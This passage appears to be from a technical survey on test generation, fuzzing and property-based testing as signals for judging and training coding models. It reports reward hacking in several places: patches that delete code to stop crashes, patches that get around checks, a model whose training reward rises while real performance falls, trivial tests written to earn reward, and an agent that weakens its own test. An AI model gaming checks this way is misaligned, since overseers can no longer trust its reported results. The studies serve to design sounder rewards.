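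Grammars of this kind guarantee valid syntax, but they cannot in general ensure that a program declares each variable before using it, or that a number on the first line matches the count of items on the second. Such constraints are common in contest problems and are easier to satisfy by writing an ordinary program to generate the inputs.

### Generator programs written by a model

A language model can write that program. It could also write test inputs directly, but it cannot output a graph with a million nodes. A short program can generate such a graph, and another from a different random seed.

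In the CodeContests+ system, one model lists a problem's constraints and the likely mistakes in solutions. It then writes an input generator and about 20 commands that run it to produce inputs of different sizes and special cases. A second model writes a *validator*, a program that checks whether an input meets every constraint. If an input fails, the validator's error message goes back to the first model, which revises the generator. A trusted solution, rather than a model, then computes the correct outputs.

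The resulting dataset had only 25 tests per problem instead of 101, but it had over 80% more problems on which the tests accepted at least 90% of correct submissions and rejected at least 90% of wrong ones. The gains in reinforcement learning with a 32-billion-parameter model were modest. Accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a separate benchmark, was 81.2% instead of 78.6% on medium problems and 34.0% instead of 32.9% on hard ones.

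The validator can be wrong too. Wang and colleagues run it on the sample inputs in the problem statement, which reveals a validator that is too strict, but they have no automatic way to notice a constraint that the model overlooked. Shi and colleagues test the validator with both invalid inputs that it should reject and unusual valid ones that it should accept, and repair it whenever it errs. A human expert had to step in for under 5% of cases, such as when the validator would have to establish that a graph has a path visiting every node exactly once. Finding such a path can be extremely slow, but a generator can avoid the search by creating the path first and then adding other edges, just as it can build a sorted list directly instead of generating random lists until one is sorted.

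The more diverse test inputs are, the harder it is to keep them all valid. The safest generator produces small variations on one simple pattern, since each more unusual pattern is another chance to break a constraint. But such a generator can miss bugs. For example, a generator might build a tree by attaching each new node to a random earlier one. All its trees are valid, but with 100,000 nodes they are typically only about 30 levels deep, so a recursive program that crashes on deep trees would pass every test. A single long chain would expose the bug, unless the validator wrongly rejected chains.

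Prompts for generators are designed to produce varied inputs. The prompt in *Solvita* (2026) calls for inputs from several "structural families", and *X-Coder* (2026) has the model use a library of ready-made random graphs, trees and strings. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* requires separate functions for edge cases, small cases, large cases and cases like the samples. Even so, *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) found many of the CodeContests+ tests so alike that they limited what reinforcement learning could achieve.

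Themis also uses a validator, a generator and a trusted solution. With most models, only 50–70% of the generated tests survived filtering. With its best model, DeepSeek-R1, Themis produced usable tests for 92.1% of problems, and these caught 95.6% of a set of wrong solutions. The tests that came with the problems caught 89.3%, and tests made by the EvalPlus method caught only 66.2%, which suggests that mutation works poorly under contest constraints. Ye and colleagues produced the wrong solutions by prompting models to imitate programmers of varying skill, so the rates may differ for the mistakes a model makes during training.

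Running every test on every rollout would take a lot of compute, so Ye and colleagues kept the tests that caught the most wrong solutions, plus some of the longest and shortest inputs. This left about 20 tests per problem, a fifth of the original number, and the detection rate fell by less than one percentage point, to 94.7%. Training a 7-billion-parameter coding model with the smaller suites raised its LiveCodeBench score from 15.9% to 20.1%, compared with 18.7% with the original tests.

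In another of their experiments, the model learned little because the tests were too easy. It trained on 10,000 random problems from KodCode, a synthetic dataset, and nearly every program soon passed, so the rewards gave almost no training signal. After they removed the easiest and most thinly tested problems, the LiveCodeBench score was 17.5%. Adding Themis tests raised it to 19.4%.

### Models trained to break programs

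The generators described so far are written before anyone sees the program under test, but a tester who can read the program can choose inputs that target its weaknesses. Shi and colleagues gave models wrong contest submissions that had passed the existing tests and asked for inputs that would make them fail. DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded on 64.83% of the submissions when it could reason at length first, and on 23.76% when it could not.

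Reinforcement learning can directly train a model to write valid and revealing tests. In *ATGEN*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained a model to read a problem and a faulty program and write one test, consisting of an input and the expected output. The model earns reward if the expected output is right, and more if the faulty program also fails the test. Once the model can write a test that the program fails, another model writes new solutions until one passes that test but fails the human-written ones. That solution becomes the next faulty program, so the bugs get harder to find as the test writer improves.

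The trained 7-billion-parameter model predicted the right output for 74% of its tests, and 37% of its tests were both correct and able to expose the bug. For GPT-4-turbo, the figures were 41% and 23%. Exposing bugs conflicts with predicting outputs correctly, because the unusual inputs that break programs are also those whose correct outputs are hard to work out. When Li and colleagues rewarded a version of the model for finding inputs that broke the program, whether or not it predicted the output correctly, 63% of its inputs broke the program, but only 45% of its predicted outputs were right. The share of tests that were correct and exposed the bug stayed near 30%.

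If a reference program is available, this conflict largely disappears, since the harness can compute the outputs and needs only the inputs. Without one, a wrongly predicted output can make a correct program fail. If 74% of predictions are correct and errors are independent, a correct program would pass ten tests only about 5% of the time, so an all-or-nothing reward would be nearly useless. Ranking programs by the share of tests they pass tolerates wrong predictions better. When Li and colleagues used ten generated tests to choose among candidate solutions, the chosen one was correct 35.0% of the time, compared with 38.3% with human-written tests.

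Code-A1 trains two separate models together, a programmer and a tester. If a single model did both jobs and could see its own code, it could earn easy rewards by writing trivial tests. The tester reads each candidate program and writes five tests, and a reference solution corrects any wrong expected outputs. The system also keeps earlier tests that the programmer's solutions failed, and removes each test once the programmer's solutions pass it.

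Let $P_{\text{new}}$ be the share of new tests that the candidate passes, $P_{\text{old}}$ the share of recorded ones, and $V$ the share of new tests that were valid as written, including their expected outputs. When there are recorded tests, the programmer's reward is the average of $P_{\text{old}}$ and $P_{\text{new}}$, and the tester's reward is

$$R_T = \alpha V + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{P_{\text{old}} - P_{\text{new}} + 1}{2}.$$

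The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between validity and difficulty. Suppose the candidate passes 90% of the recorded tests. If the tester writes five valid but trivial tests and the candidate passes them all, then $V = 1$ and the difficulty term is 0.45. If the tester writes five hard tests but gets two of the expected outputs wrong, and the candidate fails all five, then $V = 0.6$ and the difficulty term is 0.95. With $\alpha = 1$, the trivial tests score 1 and the hard ones 0.6. With $\alpha = 0$, the trivial tests score 0.45 and the hard ones 0.95. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the value used in the main experiments, the hard tests score slightly higher, at 0.775 to 0.725.

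In the experiments, $\alpha = 1$ led to trivial tests, and $\alpha = 0$ made training unstable. One program for finding three numbers that sum to zero mishandled repeated results but passed both the human-written tests and the untrained tester's tests. The trained tester learned to try inputs such as `[-2, 1, 1, 1, 1]`, which exposed the bug.

The benefit for the programmer was small. Across three benchmarks, the 1.5-billion-parameter version averaged 56.95%, compared with 56.23% when trained on human-written tests. The 7-billion-parameter version averaged 70.72%, compared with 70.37%. Most of the gain does not seem to require a tester that keeps adapting, since the small model still reached 56.75% when Wang and colleagues used the trained tester's output as a fixed list of tests. Giving the tester the candidate's code does seem to help, as the small model's score on the extended HumanEval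 tests fell from 72.69% to 68.66% without it.

Code-A1's validity check can accept inputs that violate a program's preconditions, a problem that matters more as testers improve. A test counts as valid if the reference solution runs on it without an error, the input is not a repeat and the expected output matches. An unsorted list given to a binary search can meet all three conditions. The tester gets a higher reward when programs fail, and inputs that violate a precondition make even correct programs fail, so the reward can favour them. Running a separate validator before either model gets its reward would remove that incentive wherever the precondition is known.

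## What does coverage-guided fuzzing add?

A model that reads a program can aim test inputs at its weak points. A *coverage-guided fuzzer* gets part of that benefit without a model, by recording which parts of the program each input reaches and building new inputs from those that reached somewhere new. AFL and libFuzzer, two widely used fuzzers, both work roughly like this:

1. The compiler *instruments* the program, which means that it adds a small piece of code at every branch to record when the program takes it.
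2. The fuzzer picks an input from a saved collection, which usually starts with a few valid examples.
3. It mutates a copy of that input by flipping bits, overwriting, inserting or deleting bytes, or splicing in part of another input.
4. It runs the program on the result.
5. If the input reached a branch that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds it to the collection. Otherwise it throws the input away. If the program crashed, the fuzzer reports the input.
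6. It goes back to step 2, often thousands of times per second.

Suppose a file parser crashes only when the first four bytes of its input equal one particular constant. There are $2^{32}$ possible values, or about 4.3 billion, so 100,000 uniformly random inputs hit the bug with a probability of about 0.00002. But suppose the program compares the bytes one at a time:

```c
if (data[0] == 'R')
  if (data[1] == 'I')
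    if (data[2] == 'F')
      if (data[3] == 'X')
        crash();
```

An input that starts with R reaches the second `if`, so the fuzzer saves it and mutates copies until one starts with RI. A byte has 256 possible values, so each step takes 256 random tries on average if the mutations change the right byte, and all four steps take about 1,000. If the fuzzer always mutates its newest saved input but picks one of the four bytes at random, the average is about 4,000. For a 100-byte file, the average is about 100,000, still far below 4.3 billion.

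This depends on how the program makes the comparison. If it compares all four bytes as a single 32-bit number, every wrong input takes the same branch, so the fuzzer can't detect a partial match. Fuzzers have workarounds for this common case. AFL++, AFL's successor, can split the comparison into single-byte comparisons, and libFuzzer can record the values being compared and copy the constant into the input. Symbolic execution can solve for the constant directly.

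### When coverage gives no help

Like the faulty quicksort, a function that reports leap years by returning `year % 4 == 0` runs the same code whether its answer is right or wrong. It has no branches, so the first input covers all of it, and after that the fuzzer is only generating inputs at random. The function is wrong for three century years in every 400 years, including 1900, so it fails on 0.75% of inputs if all years are equally likely. Coverage doesn't help find this bug because it only measures code that exists, and the function is missing the code for century years.

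Instrumenting a correct reference program and running it on the same inputs restores some guidance. If the reference handles century years on a separate branch, the fuzzer will save the first century year it draws, even if that year is 2000, which both programs get right. But if the generated code has a wrong formula and the reference has the correct one on the same single branch, instrumenting the reference adds no guidance.

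### What a fuzzer can count as a failure

The fuzzer in the leap-year example would also need a way to tell that "true" is the wrong answer for 1900. By default, fuzzers only look for crashes, and even many memory errors don't cause one. Meta gives the example of a C function that copies its input into an eight-byte buffer and prints it. An eight-character string overflows the buffer by one byte, because C stores a zero after the last character, but the program may keep running. AddressSanitizer, a common sanitizer, marks the memory around the buffer as off limits and stops the program at the first bad write. Other sanitizers stop the program when it reads uninitialized memory or when arithmetic overflows.

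A fuzzer can also use a time limit to catch infinite loops and slow algorithms. Assertions in the harness let the fuzzer check properties, so the harness can serve as a property-based test with coverage guidance. With a reference program, the fuzzer can do differential testing. Checking only for crashes and sanitizer reports requires neither properties nor a reference, but it misses most wrong answers.

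In *SAFuzz*, Yang, Inani and colleagues (2026) measured how well a fuzzer detects wrong programs without knowing the right answers. They had a model solve 96 programming-contest problems, using 12 prompts per problem, and labeled each solution correct or wrong with the official tests. A model also wrote the fuzzing harnesses, which checked for crashes, timeouts, signs of integer overflow and different outputs for the same input. On the half of the programs set aside for evaluation, fuzzing caught 245 of 336 wrong programs (72.9%) in 336.5 minutes, or about 35 seconds per program. The reported accuracy implies that it also flagged about 43 of the 240 correct programs.

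SAFuzz predicts which programs are likely to be faulty, skips the rest, gives riskier programs more time, and stops when coverage no longer grows. This cut the time to 141.3 minutes, but also cut the number of wrong programs caught to 226. Unit tests written by a model caught 163. Running those tests first and then fuzzing the remaining programs caught 267, so the two methods find partly different bugs, but together they still missed a fifth of the wrong programs.

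These rates are probably too favourable to fuzzing, because half of the prompts deliberately asked for flaws that fuzzers detect well, such as slow algorithms or deep recursion. Skipping programs would also be risky in training. SAFuzz skipped 231 programs, of which 33 were wrong, and a reward that accepted such programs unchecked would teach the model to write code that the predictor classifies as safe, even if it is wrong.

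### Why "no crash" is a poor reward

Suppose a model is rewarded for repairing Meta's buffer function so that it no longer crashes. The model could make the function copy at most seven characters, so that `ABCDEFGHIJ` prints as `ABCDEFG`. It could also make the function reject long strings with an error, or delete the copying and printing altogether. All three changes stop the crash, and further fuzzing with a crash oracle cannot distinguish them. Whether truncating the text is acceptable depends on what the function is for, but deleting the feature is clearly wrong and is also the easiest change.

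Models do produce such patches. Meta built AutoPatchBench from real C and C++ vulnerabilities that fuzzers had found, each with the developers' own fix. In a trial on 113 of the simpler cases, a model saw the crash report and the relevant code and could retry until its patch compiled and the original input no longer caused a crash. Meta then fuzzed each patched program for ten minutes and compared it with the developers' fixed version. Security experts also reviewed all the patches by Llama 4 Maverick that survived the fuzzing. Its results were:

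| Check | Patches remaining | Share of the 113 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Compiles and survives the original crashing input | 73 | 65% |
| Survives ten more minutes of fuzzing | 44 | 39% |
| Behaves like the developers' fix | 12 | 11% |
| Correct according to experts | 5 | 4% |

A reward for passing the fuzzing would therefore have gone to 44 patches, 39 of them wrong. The comparison with the developers' fix removed 32 of the 39 and none of the five correct ones. It ran both versions on inputs from the fuzzer and used a debugger to compare arguments, return values and local variables in a function that called the patched code. It had gaps, such as counting two timeouts as a match. Meta calls some of the patches "cheating" because they removed or changed code just to avoid the crash. Such patches were more common when the model retried within the same conversation, so more pressure to pass the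 check seems to have made the problem worse.

Running a project's existing tests as well still lets many incorrect patches through. In *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested three repair systems, each with two models, on PVBench, a set of 209 vulnerabilities from 20 projects. The systems produced 2,952 patches that stopped the original crash and passed the existing tests. Of these, 1,250 (42.3%) failed the new tests that the projects' developers wrote for the real fix.

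One vulnerability was in PHP's `range` function, which crashed on `range(9.9, '0')`. PHP accepts a number and a string here and should return a list counting down from 9.9 to 0.9. A generated patch stopped the crash but instead raised an error saying that the argument must be a string. None of the existing tests covered this case.

Some of the 1,250 rejections may be false fails, because some projects' tests require an exact error message. The new tests also gave false passes. When Yu and colleagues reviewed the patches that passed them, they found that about 10% worked only by getting around a check. For 28% of the vulnerabilities, the systems produced patches that passed the basic tests but none that passed the developers' new tests. If such a vulnerability were a training task, every reward for passing the basic tests would reinforce a patch that the new tests reject.

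### Using the broken program as a reference

AutoPatchBench and PVBench both rely on an existing fix, which a new vulnerability doesn't have. *DEEPDIFF* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) instead compares the patched program with the original vulnerable one. The two should behave differently on the input that caused the crash, but should normally agree on inputs that the original handled without crashing.

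For example, a function in the smart-card software OpenSC converted a name to a number and used the number as an array index without checking that it was within bounds. A faulty patch got the success check backwards and rejected every name that the function could convert. It stopped the resulting crash and passed the project's tests, but running both versions on any ordinary valid name shows that the patch is wrong, because the original program creates a file and the patched one doesn't.

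Sarker and Lahiri tested this on 251 wrong patches, which they made by introducing small errors into developers' fixes, and 134 correct ones. All the patches stopped the original crash. Running the patched programs on other inputs and looking only for new crashes or build failures caught 6% of the wrong patches. Comparing the patched programs' behaviour with the original program's on those inputs caught 64% but also flagged 18% of the correct patches, partly because developers sometimes deliberately change more than the crashing case.

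This would still be a large improvement for a reward. By Gupta and Joshi's formula $J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$, the crash check preserves at most 6% of the learning signal and the comparison preserves 46%. These figures are only a rough guide because the errors of both checks are repeatable.

The choice of inputs mattered as much as the comparison. When Sarker and Lahiri mutated the crashing input without coverage feedback, the comparison caught only 10% of the wrong patches. It caught 64% when a model designed the inputs after analysing each patch for possible changes in behaviour. Also running each patch on the inputs designed for the other patches raised the figure to 71%, but false alarms rose to 30%.

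### Fuzzing in a repair loop

Besides evaluating finished programs, a fuzzer can send its findings back to the model, which then tries again. This *repair loop* differs from training because the counterexample improves only the current program and leaves the model unchanged.

Translating C programs into Rust, a language whose compiler prevents most memory errors, suits this method because the original program serves as the reference. Weiss, Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues (2025) built a feedback loop around libFuzzer in *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering*. Once a translation compiles, a generated harness turns the fuzzer's raw bytes into arguments, calls the C and Rust functions with them and compares the results. The fuzzer runs until it finds a difference or reaches a time limit. If it finds a difference, the model receives the counterexample and revises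 the translation, with up to five attempts in total. A runtime error counts against the Rust code only if the C code handles the same input without an error.

On 50 mostly short C files, GPT-4o mini had a 69% chance of producing at least one accepted translation in five separate runs without feedback. Allowing one revision raised this to 78%, and allowing four raised it only to 79%. The model also received compiler errors, so not all of the gain came from fuzzing. The same fuzzer guided the repairs and determined whether they succeeded, so the results are weaker evidence of correctness than an independent re-test, such as the one of eleven translators in *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (2026).

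*Adversarial Agent Collaboration for Correctness Improvements of C to Safe Rust Translation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes ACToR, a system that also changes its fuzzer during the loop. One agent translates a C program into safe Rust, and a second looks for inputs on which the two versions behave differently. The second agent reads both programs, tries inputs by hand, and writes a fuzzer that it keeps rewriting to suit the program's input format. In each of ten rounds, it adds three failing tests to a permanent collection, and the translation has to pass the whole collection. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 on six small programs, this raised the pass rate on hidden handwritten tests from 89.2% to 98.2%.

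Li and colleagues also built a coverage-driven version of ACToR, in which they told the second agent to write tests that reached new lines of the C program instead of tests that exposed disagreements. They translated 57 command-line utilities with both versions and ran each version's translations on the other's tests. ACToR's translations passed 95.1%, while the coverage-driven version's passed 58.4%. This comparison somewhat favors ACToR, which selects tests that are hard to pass. But on the six small programs, giving the coverage-driven version 25 rounds, at about the same total cost, did not close the gap.

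Most of ACToR's advantage seems to come from the agent's search for disagreements rather than from the fuzzer. On the small programs, the translations passed 73% of the other versions' tests with the fuzzer and 71% without it. The full system took about 2.5 hours and $29 per utility, roughly twice the cost of the coverage-driven version.

### Fuzzing and sanitizer results as training rewards

Few published training runs use fuzzing or sanitizer results directly as a reward for writing code. Meta suggests using AutoPatchBench's tools this way but reports no such run. Speed is one obstacle, since fuzzing each of eight rollouts for ten minutes takes 80 minutes of computing time per prompt. Meta's *Running the AutoPatch Benchmark* recommends a machine with at least 80 processors and warns that an evaluation can still take up to eight hours.

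Another obstacle is that many vulnerability datasets cannot be run. *Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework* (2025) computes its reward without executing the code because the available data lack build environments and tests. Training for C-to-Rust translation has also used other signals. *Towards Reliable C-to-Rust Translation with Rule-Guided Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the share of tests passed with a learned score for the model's reasoning, and *Dependency-Guided Repository-Level C-to-Rust Translation with Reinforcement Alignment* (2026) uses compiler feedback.

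Rewarding a model for finding bugs is more common. Masud and colleagues describe CovRL-Fuzz, which trains an input generator by rewarding it more for reaching rarely covered code and penalizing it for invalid inputs. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a large training run that included tasks built from bugs found by OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software. The model gets a project and a description of a known bug, and must construct an input that triggers the bug.

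A crash alone would be too weak a reward here too, because a large C project can have dozens of other ways to crash. The run therefore rewards an input only if the sanitizer report shows the right type of error in the right place. Xiaomi's researchers decided against rewarding any input that crashes the vulnerable version but not the fixed one, because an incomplete fix would make correct inputs fail and unrelated changes between the versions could alter the verdict.

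*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest example for writing programs. Its system, FALCON, runs each generated program against model-written attack scripts, which resembles fuzzing without coverage feedback. During training, a program fails the security check if an attack causes a memory error or a sanitizer report, or if one of 21 rules detects another sign of a successful attack, such as an injected command. On security tests with known answers, crashes and sanitizer reports alone caught 68.3% of the violations, and adding the rules raised this to 97.4%.

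The reward gives equal weight to the share of unit tests passed and to security:

$$r = 0.5\, r_{\text{func}} + 0.5\, r_{\text{sec}}.$$

A program that does nothing would probably survive every attack and so earn 0.5, the same as a program that passes all its unit tests but has a security hole. Only a program that is both correct and secure earns 1. Without the first term, a program that does nothing would earn the full reward.

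Le and colleagues trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and measured how often their first attempt at a new task was both correct and secure. With FALCON, the larger model reached 68.7%, compared with 57.1% when the security reward came from a tool that inspects code without running it, and 54.5% when it came from a learned model. The smaller model's figures were 49.3%, 38.8% and 29.5%. With both alternative rewards, the smaller model's results on new tasks eventually fell while its training reward kept rising, which suggests that it was learning to satisfy the check rather than to write secure code. Averaging FALCON's score with either alternative worked better than FALCON alone, and the best combination reached 77.3% with the larger model. However, the training runs reused attack scripts prepared in advance, and the researchers warn that a model may learn to withstand those particular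 attacks.

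## How well do language models write property-based tests?

Checking only for crashes misses most wrong answers. A property can catch many of them, but someone has to think of it and code it, and programmers seldom do. Vikram, Sunshine and colleagues (2023) found in *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* that only 222 of about 180,000 Python packages listed Hypothesis as a dependency. A training run can include thousands of tasks, so in practice a language model would have to write most of the properties.

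### Four kinds of property

Most properties take one of these forms:

- A *round trip* applies an operation and then its inverse. Decoding an encoded message should return the original message.
- An *invariant* is a condition on a single output. Filtering a list never makes it longer.
- *Agreement with a simpler model* compares the program with one that is slower or cruder but easy to get right. An example from Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*, checks that a function returns the largest number in a list by sorting the list and taking the last item.
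- A *relation between two runs*, also called a metamorphic property, compares the outputs for two related inputs. The sine of $\pi - x$ should equal the sine of $x$, which a tester can check without knowing either value.

The simpler model that a program is tested against can be fairly large. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent tested ten widely used programs, including the job scheduler cronie. The agent wrote a 92-line Python program that calculates when a job should run according to the manual, and compared its answers with cronie's own list of run times. For a job that should run on every second day of the week, starting on Sunday, cronie also listed midnight on Monday.

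Naziri and colleagues classified 500 of the agent's tests by what they mainly checked. Invariants accounted for 47.5%, relations between two runs for 21.3%, comparisons with another implementation for 19.3% and round trips for 3.5%. In 78% of the tests, the property came from the program's documentation, so the method depends heavily on a good description of what the program should do.

### Soundness and strength

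A property test is *sound* if it never rejects a correct program (a false fail), and *strong* if it rejects many wrong ones, which reduces false passes.

A test can easily be sound without catching wrong programs, or catch wrong programs without being sound. A test that checks only whether a sorting function returns a list is sound, but nearly every wrong sorting function passes it. A test that always fails rejects every wrong program, but also every correct one. Real mistakes are less obvious. *Beyond Superficial Tests* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that ignores the values in its input and returns `[0, 1, 2]` for any list of three items. It would pass a test that checks only that the output is in order and as long as the input. A test can also be unsound even when the rule it checks is true in mathematics. The rule $\sin(\pi - x) = \sin(x)$ is true, but a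 test that demands exact equality fails at $x = 0$, because Python computes the left side as about $1.2 \times 10^{-16}$ instead of 0.

Some unsound tests reject a correct program only occasionally. In the study by Vikram and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote a test for a Python function that converts a date to its ISO calendar year and week. The test required the ISO year to be the ordinary year, or the following year if the week number was 1. But 1 January 2021 belongs to week 53 of 2020, so the test rejects the correct answer for that date. If a generator picks the year, month and day uniformly, about 0.23% of its inputs cause this kind of false failure, and a correct function fails about 37% of runs with 200 inputs. Used as a reward, the test could give two identical programs different scores, depending on the dates drawn.

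Vikram and colleagues' overall results are now mainly of historical interest. They had three models write property-based tests from the documentation of 40 Python library functions, then ran each test 1,000 times on the real library, which they assumed to be correct. With the better of two prompts, 41.74% of the tests from GPT-4, the best model, ran without errors and never failed. To measure how well the tests caught bugs, they also had GPT-4 write faulty versions of the functions, each altering the output to break one documented property. The GPT-4 tests that never failed on the real library caught a faulty version for only 20.5% of the 200 properties. At least one of these properties was wrong. A faulty version of NumPy's cumulative sum reversed the output to break the supposed rule that running totals never decrease, but the correct running totals of `[1, -1]` are 1 and 0.

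PROBE, the system in *Beyond Superficial Tests*, tries to make sound tests stronger. Once a test passes on the real library, a second agent tries to write an incorrect program that also passes. If it succeeds, the first agent has to tighten the property. For example, if the property only requires the output to be in order, the agent could also require it to contain the same elements as the input.

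The evaluation used 695 mutants of 82 library functions. With an open 80-billion-parameter model, PROBE's tests caught 78.0% of them, compared with 68.2% for the model on its own. Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, caught 70.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Reviewers read 20 tests from each system and found one unsound test from PROBE and none from Claude Code, so Claude Code's tests seem to have been cautious rather than wrong. PROBE's error came from ambiguous documentation. A function in the algebra library SymPy is documented as returning "<" if $a < b$, and PROBE's test expected this result for two increasing powers of $x$. The function compares broad classes of growth, and all positive powers of $x$ fall into the same class.

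### Finding planted bugs in PBT-Bench

PBT-Bench tests whether a model can turn documentation into properties and generators that find rare bugs. It has 100 problems based on 40 real Python libraries, in which Jing and colleagues planted 365 bugs. A model proposed the bugs and people reviewed them. Each bug breaks a documented rule but leaves the library's existing tests passing, and most appear only on unusual inputs that ordinary random generation almost never produces. For each bug, a tester could use the documentation to write a generator that finds it within 200 inputs. Jing and colleagues dropped or redesigned problems in which two reference models both found every bug.

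The agent gets the faulty library, its documentation and the existing tests, but no description of the bugs. For each bug, the harness runs each of the agent's tests on the faulty library, then again with only that bug removed. The agent gets credit for the bug if a test fails the first time and passes the second.

A test that rejects correct behaviour fails both times, so it earns no credit but receives no penalty. The score therefore measures strength much more than soundness. It also favours many narrow tests over a few broad ones, because a test that catches two bugs in the same problem still fails when only one bug is removed, and so gets credit for neither.

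Jing and colleagues used two prompts. In the open-ended prompt, they asked for a test that fails on the current library and would pass once someone fixed the bug. In the other, they explained several kinds of property and asked for at least five property tests written with Hypothesis, each covering a documented rule.

| Model | Bugs found, open-ended prompt | Bugs found, asked for property tests | Problems with every bug found, asked for property tests |
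|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 83.4% | 67.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.3% | 81.2% | 61.8% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 53.5% | 78.0% | 56.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 66.6% | 72.1% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.2% | 62.8% | 37.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.2% | 61.0% | 38.7% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 37.8% | 58.1% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 31.4% | 54.3% | 25.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 50.1% | 42.1% | 21.0% |

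The prompt made the biggest difference for Opus 4.8. With the open-ended prompt, it found at least one bug in 97% of the problems but all of them in only 12%, because it usually stopped after the first. It found 80.8% of the bugs with a third prompt, which told it to use Hypothesis and cover the whole specification but didn't explain the kinds of property. This means it could already write property tests and probably just needed to be told to test everything. Qwen 3.6 Plus did benefit from the explanations, which raised its score from 71.3% to 78.0%. Jing and colleagues suggest rewarding models in training for exposing every violation of a specification, rather than for producing one failing test.

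With the open-ended prompt, no agent used Hypothesis. The 76.7% of bugs that Sonnet 4.6 found were therefore found with hand-picked examples, which suggests that much of its success came from careful reading rather than random generation. Property tests and example tests find partly different bugs, though. Sonnet 4.6 found 86.8% of the bugs in at least two of three runs with property tests, and 95.1% with at least one of the two approaches. Tanaka and colleagues saw the same pattern in a much smaller sample of 16 faulty reference solutions from HumanEval. Claude Sonnet 4's property tests and example tests each caught 11, and together they caught 13.

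When property tests missed a bug, the property was often correct, but the test's inputs couldn't trigger the bug. In 31% of the sampled failures, the generator's range left out the values that trigger the bug. In another 31%, the agent misused `assume`, a Hypothesis function that discards inputs that don't meet a condition. For example, someone testing the faulty quicksort might use `assume` to discard every list with repeated elements, and the test could then never find the bug.

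### What happens on real software

Researchers can plant bugs to count how many a test misses, and run tests on real software to measure how often a failing test has found a real bug. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) built an agent that reads a Python module, proposes properties that the module's documentation or code supports, and tests them with Hypothesis. If a test fails, the agent decides whether the test or the module is wrong, then revises the test or writes a bug report.

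Using Claude Opus 4.1, the agent examined 933 modules from 100 packages and wrote 984 reports. Maaz and colleagues reviewed 50 of them, sampled from the 80% that a model had ranked highest. They judged 56% to be valid bugs and 32% to be worth reporting to the maintainers. Of the 21 reports with the top score on a later ranking, 18 were valid. In one case, rounding errors caused NumPy's random number generator for the Wald distribution to sometimes return negative numbers, which should never occur in that distribution. The maintainers accepted a fix.

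Even people can find it hard to tell whether a failure is a bug. The two reviewers' initial judgements agreed only weakly (κ = 0.31, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). In one case, the agent assumed that a date library's Easter function should always return a Sunday. The function returned other days in some years when using the Julian calendar, but the maintainers said this was intended because the calendar systems differ.

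Naziri and colleagues ran the same agent with a newer model, Claude Opus 5, on programs including PyTorch, PostgreSQL and the compilers GCC and Clang. They filed 180 bug reports. Maintainers confirmed 109 and rejected 3, and 68 were still pending. Other people had independently reported 44 of the confirmed bugs, so 65 were new, and maintainers have fixed 23 of those. Only 24 of the 180 reports were about crashes, uncaught exceptions or hangs, so a fuzzer looking for crashes would have missed most of these bugs. The agent's tests were not a replacement for fuzzing, because on the two compilers they found 4 crashes but missed all 23 found by MetaMut, a specialised fuzzer.

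Maintainers confirmed 45 of PROBE's 56 reports and fixed 32. They resolved five of the confirmed issues by changing the documentation rather than the code. But in both studies, the researchers checked the reports before submitting them, and Naziri and colleagues used a model to discard false alarms before that check. An automatic reward would have to act on unfiltered failures. When Naziri and colleagues examined 30 unfiltered failures from the agent's tests, only 9 were real bugs. For tests written by Vikram and colleagues' method, 4 of 30 were real.

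These figures may still make the tests look worse than they would be in training, because mature software contains few bugs to find. Suppose property tests reject 10% of correct functions and 60% of wrong ones. If 5% of the functions are wrong, only 24% of the rejected functions are wrong. If half are wrong, as might happen when a model attempts a hard task, 86% of the functions that the same tests reject are wrong.

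Mo, Ulfat and colleagues (2026) measured soundness and strength more directly in *PROGRESS*. They had Claude Opus 4.8 write properties for methods from 25 Java systems, chosen partly for their good documentation. They discarded 64 of the 880 properties (7%) as unsound because these failed on the unmodified code. Since a method usually has several properties, the failures affected a larger share of methods, 43 of 190 (23%). A reward that required a program to pass every property would therefore have rejected the original code for nearly a quarter of the methods.

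The remaining properties caught 328 of 562 planted bugs (58%). They caught 47 of the 55 bugs that replaced a return value, but only 16 of the 80 that shifted a boundary, such as by replacing `>=` with `>`. When the model got only the documentation and the method's signature (its name and types), without the code, it wrote far fewer properties, and they caught 18% of the bugs. That may be closer to training, where the only code available might be the program under test, which could be wrong.

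Mo and colleagues also used the preconditions to guide the search for inputs. Their system scores each input by how many of a property's preconditions it meets and mutates the highest-scoring ones, much as coverage-guided fuzzers mutate inputs that reach new code. They tested it on 150 properties whose preconditions random inputs rarely met. Within three minutes, it found inputs that met every precondition for 70 of them, compared with 18 for ordinary random generation. One property needed a data object with a field called "name", which none of 1,000 random objects had.

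An agent that revises its own tests can also weaken them. While testing a PyTorch function, Naziri and colleagues' agent found and reported a failure on calls with no dimensions to rearrange, but the final version of its test no longer generated such calls, so it would have missed the bug. A harness that lets a model adjust its tests until its own program passes would create the same risk.

### Can a model test its own code?

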